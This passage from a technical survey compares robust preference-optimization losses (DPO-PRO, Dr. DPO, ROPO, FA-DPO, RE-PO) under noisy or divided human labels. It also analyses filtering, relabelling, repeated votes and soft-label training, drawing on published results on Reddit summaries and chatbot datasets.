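*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents DPO-PRO, which starts from a score $q$ for each pair, such as the share of annotators who preferred the first summary. The method assumes the true share may lie up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ above or below $q$, where ρ is a setting, and trains on the value in that range that gives the current policy the highest loss. This is "distributionally robust" in the usual sense. Labels to which the policy assigns low probability gain weight, whereas in Dr. DPO they lose weight.

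Write $m$ for the margin in favour of the first summary. Because $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$, the method amounts to ordinary training on the score $q$ plus a penalty of

$$\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|,$$

with a limit that keeps the share between 0 and 1. If $q$ is above one half, the predicted preference settles at $q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, or at 50% if that is higher. Suppose ρ is 0.1. Nine votes out of ten give a prediction of 81% and seven out of ten give 56%. Six out of ten give no preference at all.

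DPO-PRO adds no penalty when the vote is unanimous, however few people voted. With one label per pair, as in most of the Reddit comparisons, $q$ is always 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, which gives every pair the same penalty rate, or taking scores from an AI judge or a reward model. Outside scores avoid relying on the policy's own estimates, but they bring in the errors of the judge or reward model.

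### When the model is wrong and the label is right

Dr. DPO and ROPO weight each pair using only $h$, so they can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one when the model has misjudged the pair. FA-DPO and RE-PO add information about the pair or the annotator but still rely heavily on the margin. The table shows how strongly a label influences training compared with a label on which the model is undecided.

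| Method | Model agrees, $h=2$ | Model disagrees, $h=-2$ | Model disagrees strongly, $h=-4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.24 | 1.76 | 1.96 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| FA-DPO or RE-PO, flip rate 10% | 0.26 | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| FA-DPO or RE-PO, flip rate 30% | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Suppose the policy favours a garbled kind of summary by a margin of 4, while 83% of the labels correctly mark the alternative as better. If gradient descent acts directly on the margin, and both losses give undecided pairs gradients of the same size, Dr. DPO takes about seven times as long as DPO to reduce the margin to zero. ROPO's filter might discard the correct labels before they had any effect. In the Reddit test, 40% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had labels that nobody had flipped, although some of those labels may have been annotators' own mistakes.

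The problem is worse when annotators share a bias. In the earlier example, where a bias towards length gives the worse summary 57% of the votes, the ROPO loss would raise the predicted preference for that summary to about 84%, and Dr. DPO at its default setting would push it towards 100%. Both losses give less weight to labels that contradict the model's prediction, and here those labels are the votes for the better summary, which could correct the model.

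The usual defence is to wait until the model has learned something before using it to judge labels. FA-DPO first trains the policy with ordinary DPO, then fits the flip model, and after this warm-up updates the two in turn. In a test on chatbot responses with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97 to 99% with the warm-up and 77 to 85% without it. The warm-up is meant to work because networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. That helps against scattered mistakes, but a preference for length is a general pattern too, and the policy may learn it during the warm-up.

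RE-PO's early resemblance to label smoothing serves a similar purpose, since the policy's predictions have little influence while its margins are small. Wu and colleagues leave the choice to the developer, who can raise β′ to 2 to trust contradicted labels more. In their experiments, the best value fell as the noise increased. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can remove important prompts along with bad labels. Their resampling step restores the prompts but not the original judgements, because each new pair compares one of the original texts with a sample from the model.

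None of these safeguards addresses close pairs, where annotators make most of their errors. Dr. DPO's default setting gives the most weight to pairs whose two summaries the model scores about equally, and ROPO's weight also peaks near that point. FA-DPO can in principle do better, because it uses the size of the margin as a feature and can learn a flip rate near 50% for close pairs. DPO-PRO removes close pairs from training almost entirely if it has a reliable score for them.

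### Results side by side

The table shows each method's result as the share of flipped labels rises, from 0 to 40% unless stated otherwise. "HH" is Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. The win rates from Liang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and *When Human Preferences Flip* come from language model judges. The opponents differ between tests, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

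| Data, model and measure | Flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | Other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Mistral-7B, win rate | Random | 63.0 → 49.6 | 59.4 → 49.4 | 62.4 → 52.6 | 79.0 → 75.8 | | Liang and colleagues |
| TL;DR, Llama-2-7B, win rate | Random | 56.8 → 35.2 | 52.2 → 43.0 | 54.8 → 46.0 | 78.8 → 79.2 | | Liang and colleagues |
| HH, Pythia-2.8B, accuracy | Random | 63.6 → 55.2 | 63.5 → 55.3 | 64.4 → 57.1 | | Dr. DPO: 66.2 → 58.8 | Wu and colleagues |
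| HH, Pythia-2.8B, win rate | Random | 54.4 → 49.0 | 51.5 → 45.7 | 52.2 → 53.5 | | Dr. DPO: 56.7 → 61.7 | Wu and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B, win rate | Random | 90.6 → 82.7 | 76.3 → 58.9 | 87.0 → 83.2 | 91.1 → 87.7 | | Liang and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B, accuracy | By features | 68.2 → 51.9 | 67.2 → 53.9 | 70.1 → 47.7 | 70.8 → 54.1 | FA-DPO: 73.1 → 70.8 | *When Human Preferences Flip* |
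| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B, win rate | By features | 67.0 → 64.4 | 66.7 → 67.1 | 65.6 → 57.8 | 66.8 → 67.3 | FA-DPO: 66.9 → 69.8 | *When Human Preferences Flip* |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B, win rate, 20 to 40% flipped | By features | 62.9 → 56.1 | 64.5 → 56.1 | 59.8 → 55.9 | 62.8 → 50.3 | FA-DPO: 65.1 → 68.5 | *When Human Preferences Flip* |

When trained on the original Reddit summary labels, ROPO beats DPO by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama. Liang and colleagues take such gains as a sign that those labels contain a lot of noise. But the Llama policy did just as well when 40% of the labels were flipped, which removes four fifths of their average signal. A method that learned only from the labels would probably have done worse.

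The resampled pairs may explain part of this. They treat a text from the dataset as better than a new sample from the model regardless of the original label, so flipped labels don't affect them directly. The test then compares the policy's summaries with preferred summaries from the same dataset. But resampling changed the win rate by less than 2 points on UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses labelled mostly by AI, which weakens this explanation. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the new loss added 3.7 points to DPO's result and filtering added another 1.7, although the paper calls filtering the most effective part.

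Results also depend on training time. On the Reddit data with 20% of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate with Mistral fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three, while ROPO's rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. *When Human Preferences Flip* trained each method for only one pass, which may be why ROPO did worse than DPO there with Llama and 40% of the labels flipped.

ROPO's lead was much smaller in repeated runs by another group. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports averages over ten random seeds. On HH, DPO's win rate fell from 84.5% with no labels flipped to 79.6% with 40% flipped, and ROPO's fell from 86.3% to 81.2%. The sigmoid loss, which is ROPO's added term used alone, fell from 85.8% to 82.1%. Individual runs varied by 1 to 2 points. On UltraFeedback, ROPO led DPO by 2.6 to 4.5 points.

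In the same runs, the losses that use a single flip rate had little advantage over ordinary DPO. On HH, conservative and robust DPO stayed within about a point of ordinary DPO at every noise level. On UltraFeedback, robust DPO again matched DPO, and conservative DPO did slightly worse once labels were flipped.

On HH, Dr. DPO was 2.6 points more accurate than DPO with the original labels and 3.6 points more accurate with 40% of them flipped, so most of its advantage existed before the experiment added any noise. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors already in the data, but the loss may instead suit the training set-up better. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. Flips can't add information about quality, so a rise that large suggests these win rates are unstable.

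FA-DPO has by far the largest lead in accuracy under feature-based flips. With the small Pythia model and 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, it beat the other methods by 17 to 23 points. Its lead in win rate over ROPO, the next best method, was only 2.6 points in that test. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap in win rate was 12.4 points.

Cao and colleagues report that adding RE-PO to DPO and three related losses raises win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, by up to 7.0 points. They also report clear gains on MultiPref, a dataset with real labels from several annotators.

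### From artificial flips to real disagreement

Randomly flipped labels are unusually easy for these methods to find, because clear pairs are as likely to be flipped as close ones. Real annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where the model's predictions give little evidence that a label is wrong and there may be no right answer.

The feature-based test of FA-DPO is more realistic because the error rate varies, but it suits the method in two ways. First, the researchers removed UltraFeedback pairs with a small difference in score before adding the flips. This cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400 and removed many pairs on which people would disagree. Second, they chose the flips with a logistic model of the same form that FA-DPO uses to find them, though they gave FA-DPO only the length features to make the match less exact.

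This may explain why FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 30% or 40% of labels flipped (71%) than with 10% flipped (67%). When a fixed rule reverses more labels, the method has more examples it can use to learn to undo the rule. Annotators who overlook a false statement or weigh coverage differently don't follow a fixed rule like that.

To test DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues change the scores instead of individual labels. They treat an existing reward model's scores as the truth and move each one towards 50%, so that a score of 90% becomes 74% at a noise level of 20%. This imitates an underconfident judge. The preferred response stays the same in every pair, so the test can't show what happens when a judge confidently prefers the wrong one.

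The gains are mostly small in the runs without added flips, which are the closest to ordinary annotation. FA-DPO raised accuracy on the full UltraFeedback training set by about 5 points over DPO but left the win rate unchanged. Accuracy on held-out labels is a weak test of these losses, because those labels come from the same source and carry the same biases. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence, so a model that turns a 57% majority for longer summaries into near certainty scores the same as one that predicts 57%.

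## Filtering comparisons and collecting more votes

A developer can also keep the ordinary loss and change the data by dropping doubtful comparisons, replacing their labels or paying for more votes. Dropping pairs is the cheapest option, but it removes information as well as errors. Experiments on Reddit summaries have given conflicting results on whether it is worthwhile.

### Two conflicting results

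Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate. In one attempt, they applied the confidence cut-offs from their validation set (80% expected agreement with the researchers) to the training data. The less confident choices were less useful for training than the confident ones, but the model still did worse without them. Leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement rates didn't help either. The paper gives no figures for these tests.

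Gao and colleagues found that filtering can work well. They converted the gap between two summaries' gold scores into a confidence,

$$c = \sigma\big(|r^*(y_1) - r^*(y_2)|\big),$$

and trained only on pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, removed over half of the pairs. It still improved the win rate at every level of stochastic and Gaussian noise, for both summaries and dialogue. Filtering did not help against random flips, and a threshold of 0.99 removed so much data that results got worse for every kind of noise.

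This confidence depends only on the size of the gap, so the filter removes close pairs whether their labels are right or wrong. With stochastic noise at an overall rate of 20%, the error rate is 18% for a pair exactly at the threshold and 50% for a pair with equal scores. Most errors are therefore in the discarded pairs. With random flips, the error rate is 20% on both sides of the threshold, so filtering only shrinks the dataset.

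This result conflicts with the earlier one largely because the two used different sources of confidence. Gao and colleagues took confidence from the gold reward model, which also supplied the clean labels and scored the finished summaries. No practitioner has such a model. A developer's own reward model is trained on the same doubtful labels it is supposed to check, and an annotator's own confidence is a much weaker guide than the true gap in quality.

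A rough calculation shows how good a filter has to be. As before, a pair with flip rate $\varepsilon_i$ contributes an average signal of $1-2\varepsilon_i$ at the start of training, while the random scatter grows with the square root of the number of pairs. Keeping a share $k$ of the data therefore pays only if

$$(1-2\varepsilon_{\text{kept}})\,\sqrt{k} \;>\; 1-2\varepsilon_{\text{all}}.$$

For the 2020 data, agreement with researchers can stand in for the flip rate, because twice the agreement rate minus 1 is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$. This quantity is 0.60 for the confident choices (80% agreement) and 0.46 for all choices (73%). If the cut-off removed half of the pairs, the left side would be 0.42, below the 0.46 for all pairs, so filtering would be slightly worse than keeping every pair.

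In the experiment with gold scores, the overall error rate is 20%, so the right-hand side is 0.60. A filter that keeps half of the pairs then helps only if the error rate among the kept pairs is below about 8%. If the gaps below the threshold are evenly spread, the average error rate is 32% for the discarded pairs and about 8% for the kept pairs, so filtering would make little difference. The actual improvement was larger, perhaps because a pair with a wide gap in quality also shows more clearly what makes a summary good.

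By the same reasoning, dropping a single pair helps only if its signal is less than half the average. When the average flip rate is 17%, that means a flip rate above about one third, so even an annotator who is wrong 30% of the time is worth keeping by this measure. This fits the result for the weaker annotators, especially since the team had already dismissed the worst ones.

### Clear pairs, close pairs and a mixture

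Gooding and Mansoor tested directly whether a reward model learns more from pairs on which people agree. From the OpenAI comparisons with more than one annotator, they drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each:

- a high-agreement set, with preference for pairs that had many votes
- a low-agreement set, with the same preference
- a balanced set that covered a range of agreement levels
- a random set

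They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen pairs. The balanced set gave the most accurate reward model and the fastest improvement. The low-agreement set was clearly the worst.

The paper shows the accuracies only as curves on a graph. An accuracy of around 70% on 1,267 test pairs has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the researchers describe no repeated training runs. They acknowledge that the random and balanced sets were similar, because relatively few pairs had repeated votes. The balanced set's small lead over the random one is therefore weak evidence that balancing helps. The results do show that choosing the pairs with the highest agreement brought no advantage over choosing at random.

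Gooding and Mansoor then compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings in SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries of news articles. The experts rated coherence (good structure), consistency (factual agreement with the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of content). The table gives Kendall rank correlations for the most accurate version of each reward model, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The last column is the mean of the other four.

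| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Balanced | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-1, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Gooding and Mansoor emphasise the balanced set's results for coherence and relevance, which automatic measures usually capture poorly. But the random set had the highest average, and the balanced set did much worse than the random and high-agreement sets on factual consistency. They conclude that a reward model learns different aspects of quality from comparisons with different levels of agreement.

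The correlations were probably computed over only 17 summarisation systems rather than over individual summaries. Except for fluency, where ties are likely, every value matches a multiple of 1/68 after rounding, as expected with 17 items. With that few items, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of 0.18, and most of the differences between the three better training sets are no larger than that.

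Finally, the researchers used each reward model to train a small summarisation policy and scored it with ROUGE. The balanced set again gave the best result before the policy began to overfit, and the low-agreement set gave the worst. ROUGE is a poor measure here because it predicts human choices between two summaries from the same model only slightly better than chance.

The accuracy test also favours a model trained on the random set over one trained only on clear cases, because the test pairs came from the same mixture of easy and hard cases as the random set. Annotators must have been almost evenly split on some of the test pairs, and no model can reliably predict those labels.

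The poor result for the low-agreement set doesn't prove that difficult pairs are bad training material, because the labels on those pairs were also unreliable. If 40% of the labels marked the worse summary as better, 2,000 of them would carry about as much information as 180 labels with the usual flip rate of 17%. Separating the two effects would require an experiment on difficult pairs with reliable labels.

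Gooding and Mansoor suggest generating and labelling clear pairs automatically, for example by damaging a good summary, so that annotators can focus on subtle ones. This could save money, but a single vote is least informative on subtle pairs.

### Relabelling the Reddit comparisons

*RLTHF* divides the work in a similar way, with a language model labelling everything first and people checking only a small part. Its procedure has four steps:

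1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these labels, and the researchers rank the pairs by how strongly it supports each label.
3. They accept the labels with the strongest support and reverse those that the reward model contradicts most strongly. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, which count several times each, and from the accepted ones. It leaves out much of the doubtful middle. The cycle then repeats.

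The researchers ran this on a quarter of the Reddit pairs and used the final reward model to label the rest. With human labels for 7% of the pairs, accuracy on test data rose from 78.8% for GPT-4o alone to 88.0%. They then trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their summaries with the supervised model's. The win rate was 62.3% with this method, 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone, 59.8% when the same number of human labels went to randomly chosen pairs, and 60.2% with human labels for every pair.

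The method reached 62.4% when it started from the weaker GPT-4o mini's labels, compared with 56.4% for those labels alone. The choice of pairs to check therefore seems to matter more than the quality of the first labels.

However, the "human" labels in this test were the corrected set described earlier, in which the researchers had reversed the 20% of original labels that a trained model contradicted. This explains how a reward model could reach 88% when annotators agree with one another only 72% of the time. The researchers also simulated the human checks by looking up these labels. Real annotators would be less reliable, especially if people tend to disagree on the pairs that are difficult for a language model. The 2-point lead over full human labelling could be due to chance, since each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 test posts.

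Without any human checks, the method raised accuracy on the Reddit data only from 74.7% to 75.2% in five rounds, compared with 83.7% when people checked some pairs in each round. When the researchers kept the human checks but gave them no extra weight and included doubtful pairs, accuracy reached only 76.0%. Having a reward model correct its own training labels seems to help little, because the model has no new information about which summary is better.

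### Removing or reversing doubtful labels

The largest comparison of cleaning methods uses chatbot data. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, applied 13 methods to four preference datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO, and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average score for the methods that come in two versions, one that removes suspicious pairs and one that reverses their labels. Higher scores are better, but they can be compared only within a column.

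| Who identifies the suspicious pairs | Treatment | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o | Reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Eight reward models trained on the same data | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Eight reward models trained on the same data | Reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
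| Majority of six public reward models | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six public reward models | Reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs usually worked better than reversing them, and the rule for single pairs suggests why. Reversing a label that is wrong with probability $w$ gives a signal of $2w-1$, which exceeds half the average signal only when $w$ is above about two thirds, again assuming an average flip rate of 17%. Most suspicious pairs probably have a roughly even chance of being wrong, so their labels would be about as unreliable after reversal. *RLTHF* partly avoids this problem by reversing only the labels that its reward model contradicts most strongly.

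Yeh and Li found another reason when they examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the six-model majority had marked as suspicious. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data, and reversing the label can't fix such a pair. This problem should be smaller for Reddit summaries, since every pair comes with a complete post, although reversing the label also can't fix a pair of equally inaccurate summaries.

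Using reward models trained on the same data to select pairs for removal brought almost no improvement, even though Yeh and Li report this method's result at the best of four removal rates. The public reward models were trained on other data, so they could add outside information, as the gold model did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But the reward model used to evaluate the results may have similar preferences to the public ones, which would exaggerate the benefit.

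A second measure was how often GPT-4o judged that a model trained on cleaned data won or tied against the one trained on uncleaned data. Ties count as successes, so a model that is no better can still score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored at least 58%, although ten of them lowered the average reward.

Yeh and Li's results vary too irregularly to support a general removal rate, although they put the best rate at 20 to 30%. When the reward models trained on UltraFeedback were used to select which pairs to remove, the score was always lower than without cleaning, and it fell steadily from 3.99 with 10% removed to 3.73 with 40% removed.

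Removing the pairs that the six-model majority rejected also improved robust DPO, which modifies the DPO loss, on all four datasets. Without cleaning, robust DPO scored below ordinary DPO on all four.

### Choosing pairs by difficulty

Recent studies also disagree about close pairs. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. Pairs with a small difference in score worked poorly in DPO. In most cases, the best pairs combined a response scoring two standard deviations above the average with another scoring two below it, and they worked better than pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

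By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports better results from selecting difficult pairs, as measured by the policy's margin, than from an existing method based on score differences. The two findings are compatible if "difficult" and "close" mean different things. A pair may be difficult for a policy that can't yet detect a factual error, even though every careful reader would choose the same summary. Such a pair is very useful for training. If the summaries are equally good, the policy's margin may be just as small, but the label carries almost no information.

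*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests ambiguous pairs in simulation by replacing between 10% and 80% of the comparisons with ones where the probability of preferring one option lay between 40% and 60%. The reward model got worse as more comparisons were replaced, and the paper suggests filtering such pairs out. But this test compares ambiguous pairs with clear ones. Filtering removes ambiguous pairs without replacing them, so the useful test would be to train with and without them.

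### Three votes or three pairs

Suppose a project can afford three more votes. It can give all three to one pair and use the majority, or give one vote to each of three pairs. With a flip rate of 17%, a majority of three is wrong about 7.5% of the time. The earlier estimate of data requirements says that a label's value is proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so the majority label is worth

$$\left(\frac{1-2\times 0.075}{1-2\times 0.168}\right)^2 \approx 1.6$$

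single labels. It costs three times as much.

The result is similar for other flip rates. Writing $s$ for $1-2\varepsilon$, the majority label is worth $\big(\tfrac{3-s^2}{2}\big)^2$ single labels.

| Flip rate of one vote | Error rate of a majority of three | Value in single labels | Cost in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.4 | 3 |
| 17% | 7.5% | 1.6 | 3 |
| 30% | 22% | 2.0 | 3 |
| 40% | 35% | 2.2 | 3 |

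Repeated votes are worth more when annotators are less reliable, but a majority label from three votes is never worth more than 2.25 single-vote comparisons. Asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree gives the same majority label and lowers the average to 2.3 votes per comparison in the Reddit data, but this is still more than the 1.6 single-vote comparisons that the label is worth under the flip model. The observed rise in agreement with researchers, from 72% to 77%, implies a slightly lower value of 1.5.

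This scaling is only a guide, because it comes from a rough estimate of the gradient at the start of training and from the upper bound for robust DPO. An upper bound limits how badly a method can do, so the real loss from noise may be smaller or scale differently with the amount of data.

Stiennon and colleagues measured an accuracy gain of 1.1 points per doubling of the data, over a range of 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. At that rate, tripling the number of pairs (1.6 doublings) would add roughly 1.7 points. Collecting two extra votes on every existing pair would be equivalent to 0.7 doublings and add roughly 0.8 points. Neither gain is large, and doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points without any new labels.

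*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which studies other kinds of annotation, also supports spreading votes. The task is to predict how a whole panel of annotators will vote after seeing a few of the votes. On three emotion datasets, the second additional vote on an item improved the predictions only 32 to 38% as much as the first. In all 15 settings simulated with a fixed budget, spreading votes evenly did better than concentrating them, and the difference was significant in 14. The researchers caution that this isn't a universal rule.

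The calculation also assumes that new pairs are easy to obtain. This is true for Reddit posts, because a model can write two more summaries at almost no cost. But a hospital that wants summaries of a few thousand confidential records may run out of records before it spends its budget. It could then spend the rest only on extra votes or on more pairs of summaries for each record.

Human votes have also become cheap for some projects. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combines human and AI labelling, estimates a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months, or roughly 100,000 altogether. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 of the project's curated pairs beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. People labelled only a few percent of the final data, but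 the researchers credit that work with most of the improvement.

### Test sets and checks on annotators

Repeated votes are more useful in test data. Under the flip model, taking the majority of three votes raises the highest possible accuracy from 83% to 92.5%, which makes it much clearer how many of the remaining errors come from the reward model. However, single votes on more pairs are still a better use of money when deciding which of two reward models is better, since random flips don't change the ranking.

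That advice changes when opinions really differ, because the result may then depend on who votes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters a test needs to find a statistically reliable difference between two models. Accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Summary comparisons may need fewer raters, but three votes could be too few if some annotators consistently prefer brevity and others coverage.

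Shared pairs are also needed to check annotators. If one annotator is wrong 30% of the time and the others 17%, that annotator would agree with another on about 63% of pairs, compared with the normal 72%. This gap exceeds two standard errors after about 120 shared pairs. If the annotator is instead compared with the majority vote of three others, the expected rates are 67% and 78%, and about 70 pairs are enough. For an annotator who labels thousands of pairs, either number fits easily within the 10 to 20% of work that Stiennon and colleagues assigned to their shared pool. Researchers also need to label some of the same pairs to catch any bias that the annotators share.

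## Training on divided opinion

A vote of 12 to 10 produces the same majority label as a vote of 22 to 0, but many researchers think a model should learn the difference. Gooding and Mansoor trace this view to work on sentiment and emotion, where Ovesdotter Alm argued in 2011 that seeking a single true answer is impractical and unnecessary. They also cite a model trained to predict how annotators' labels divide, which did better even at part-of-speech tagging, a much less subjective task.

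### The share of votes as a target

Let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer summary A, and let $h$ now be the model's margin in favour of A. The soft-label loss is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(h) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-h).$$

DPO can be trained on soft labels, where $p$ is the probability that summary A is preferred to summary B. Conservative DPO is the case where A is the recorded winner and $p$ is 1 − ε for every pair, with ε the assumed rate of label errors. Soft labels can also differ from pair to pair. Each pair's margin, which is the implicit reward of A minus that of B, settles at $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

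Annotators split 11 to 11 on the road-trip summaries, so $p$ is 0.5 and the target margin is zero. If the margin is 2 in either direction, the loss is 1.13 instead of the minimum of 0.69, and training pushes the margin back towards zero. Ordinary DPO with a single vote would push it towards whichever summary that annotator chose. For the summaries about dating a married man, all 22 votes went to the same one, so the soft-label loss equals the ordinary DPO loss and has no finite target margin.

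Even 22 votes can't establish that everyone would agree, however. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary vote to each side.

| Votes | Share | Target margin | Corrected share | Corrected target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 11 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 12 to 10 | 55% | 0.18 | 54% | 0.17 |
| 1 to 0 | 100% | None | 67% | 0.69 |
| 3 to 0 | 100% | None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 22 to 0 | 100% | None | 96% | 3.14 |

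With one vote per pair, the corrected loss is cDPO with ε at one third.

The soft-label loss is also the average of the ordinary DPO losses for the individual votes. A project that keeps every vote as a separate comparison is therefore training on soft labels, except that a pair with 22 votes counts 22 times as much as a pair with one. Training on one vote per pair leads to the same target if the model sees enough similar pairs, because a random vote favours A with probability $p$, and collecting more votes per pair reduces the scatter around that target. Using majority labels changes the target, since with enough voters a 60% preference becomes a 100% label.

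### Where the share can come from

Votes from randomly chosen annotators give an unbiased but rough estimate of $p$ for the group they were drawn from. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is 26 percentage points with three votes and 10 points with 22. Huang, Sharma and Mao point out that the true share is hard to estimate in typical preference data because each prompt appears only once or a few times.

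The nine-point scale in the OpenAI comparisons gives some information about every pair, even those with a single vote. But it records one person's confidence, and two people can confidently disagree if one wants a short summary and the other wants a detailed one. Annotators may also use the scale differently.

Researchers could use the shared pool of questions to convert these ratings into shares. If other annotators agree with someone's hesitant choices 58% of the time and with their confident choices 85% of the time, then 0.58 and 0.85 are reasonable values of $p$ for that person's other hesitant and confident labels. Spacing the nine grades evenly between 0 and 1 has no such justification.

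An AI annotator can supply a probability for any pair at little cost. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), Furuta and colleagues questioned PaLM 2-L much as Lee and colleagues had, and used its average probability for each answer as the label. On the original Reddit pairs and two chatbot datasets, most of the resulting preferences were between 95% and 100%.

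Those numbers can't be human vote shares. If at least 95% of people preferred the same summary in each pair, two annotators would agree at least 90% of the time, but on the Reddit data they agree 72% of the time. Dividing the model's log-odds by a constant can reduce general overconfidence. For example, a constant of 3.5 turns 97% into 73%. But choosing the constant requires some pairs with repeated human votes, and rescaling can't help if the pairs the model scores near 50% aren't the ones that divide people.

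### Geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues object that the soft-label loss wastes effort on evenly divided pairs. When two summaries are equally good, it still forces the policy to keep a particular balance between them. Their alternative replaces the probability of the winning summary with a weighted geometric average, $\pi(y_1)^p\,\pi(y_2)^{1-p}$, and swaps the two exponents for the loser. They do the same for the reference policy. In the difference of logarithms, everything reduces to a factor of $2p-1$, and the loss becomes

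$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,h\big).$$

A pair that divides annotators evenly now has no effect on training, and a pair on which they all agree has the same effect as in DPO. The table compares how strongly training pushes the model towards summary A at the start and once the model favours A by a margin of 2.

| Share preferring A | Soft label, $h=0$ | Geometric, $h=0$ | Soft label, $h=2$ | Geometric, $h=2$ |
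|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The soft-label and geometric-averaging losses start with identical gradients. Later in training, soft labels hold the margin at the level that matches the vote, while geometric averaging keeps increasing it for any majority, however small. Geometric averaging thus weights each pair by its split, but the model doesn't learn the split as a probability.

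To test the method on Reddit summaries, Furuta and colleagues first had to create pairs with less certain labels. They paired the preferred summary from each original pair with a new one by PaLM 2-L, then trained the smaller PaLM 2-XS on the resulting set of about 93,000 pairs. PaLM 2-L then compared the trained models' summaries of 1,000 posts with its own.

The starting model won 16.2% of these comparisons, DPO 16.9%, soft labels 17.2% and geometric averaging 19.3%. With IPO in place of DPO, the win rates were 20.4% for the ordinary loss, 19.7% for soft labels and 21.9% for geometric averaging. The researchers report the gains from geometric averaging as statistically significant. But each win rate has a standard error of just over one percentage point, and averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins puts geometric averaging only 0.1 points ahead of soft labels (41.7% to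 41.6%). The model that judged the results also supplied the training labels.

The differences were larger on Plasma Plan, a set of step-by-step plans for everyday tasks, where more of the labels were uncertain. The model trained with soft labels won 76.0% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L, the DPO model 83.2% and the geometric-averaging model 85.5%. Yet the soft-label model was, on average, the best of the three at predicting which plan the AI annotator preferred. Furuta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing well. A model can accurately estimate how strongly one text is preferred to another and still assign its highest probability to a mediocre text that was common in its earlier training. If it always picks the most likely next word, it will tend to produce that text.

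The choice of β may explain part of the lead, as in the film-review test of rDPO. The researchers raised β for geometric averaging to offset that loss's smaller gradients, and a lower β might have helped the soft-label loss.

### When 60% want short summaries

Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two accurate summaries and 40% always prefer the fuller one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that a single reward model that can fit each pair separately learns the share of votes. In this example, it predicts a 60% preference for the shorter summary, which corresponds to a reward margin of 0.41.

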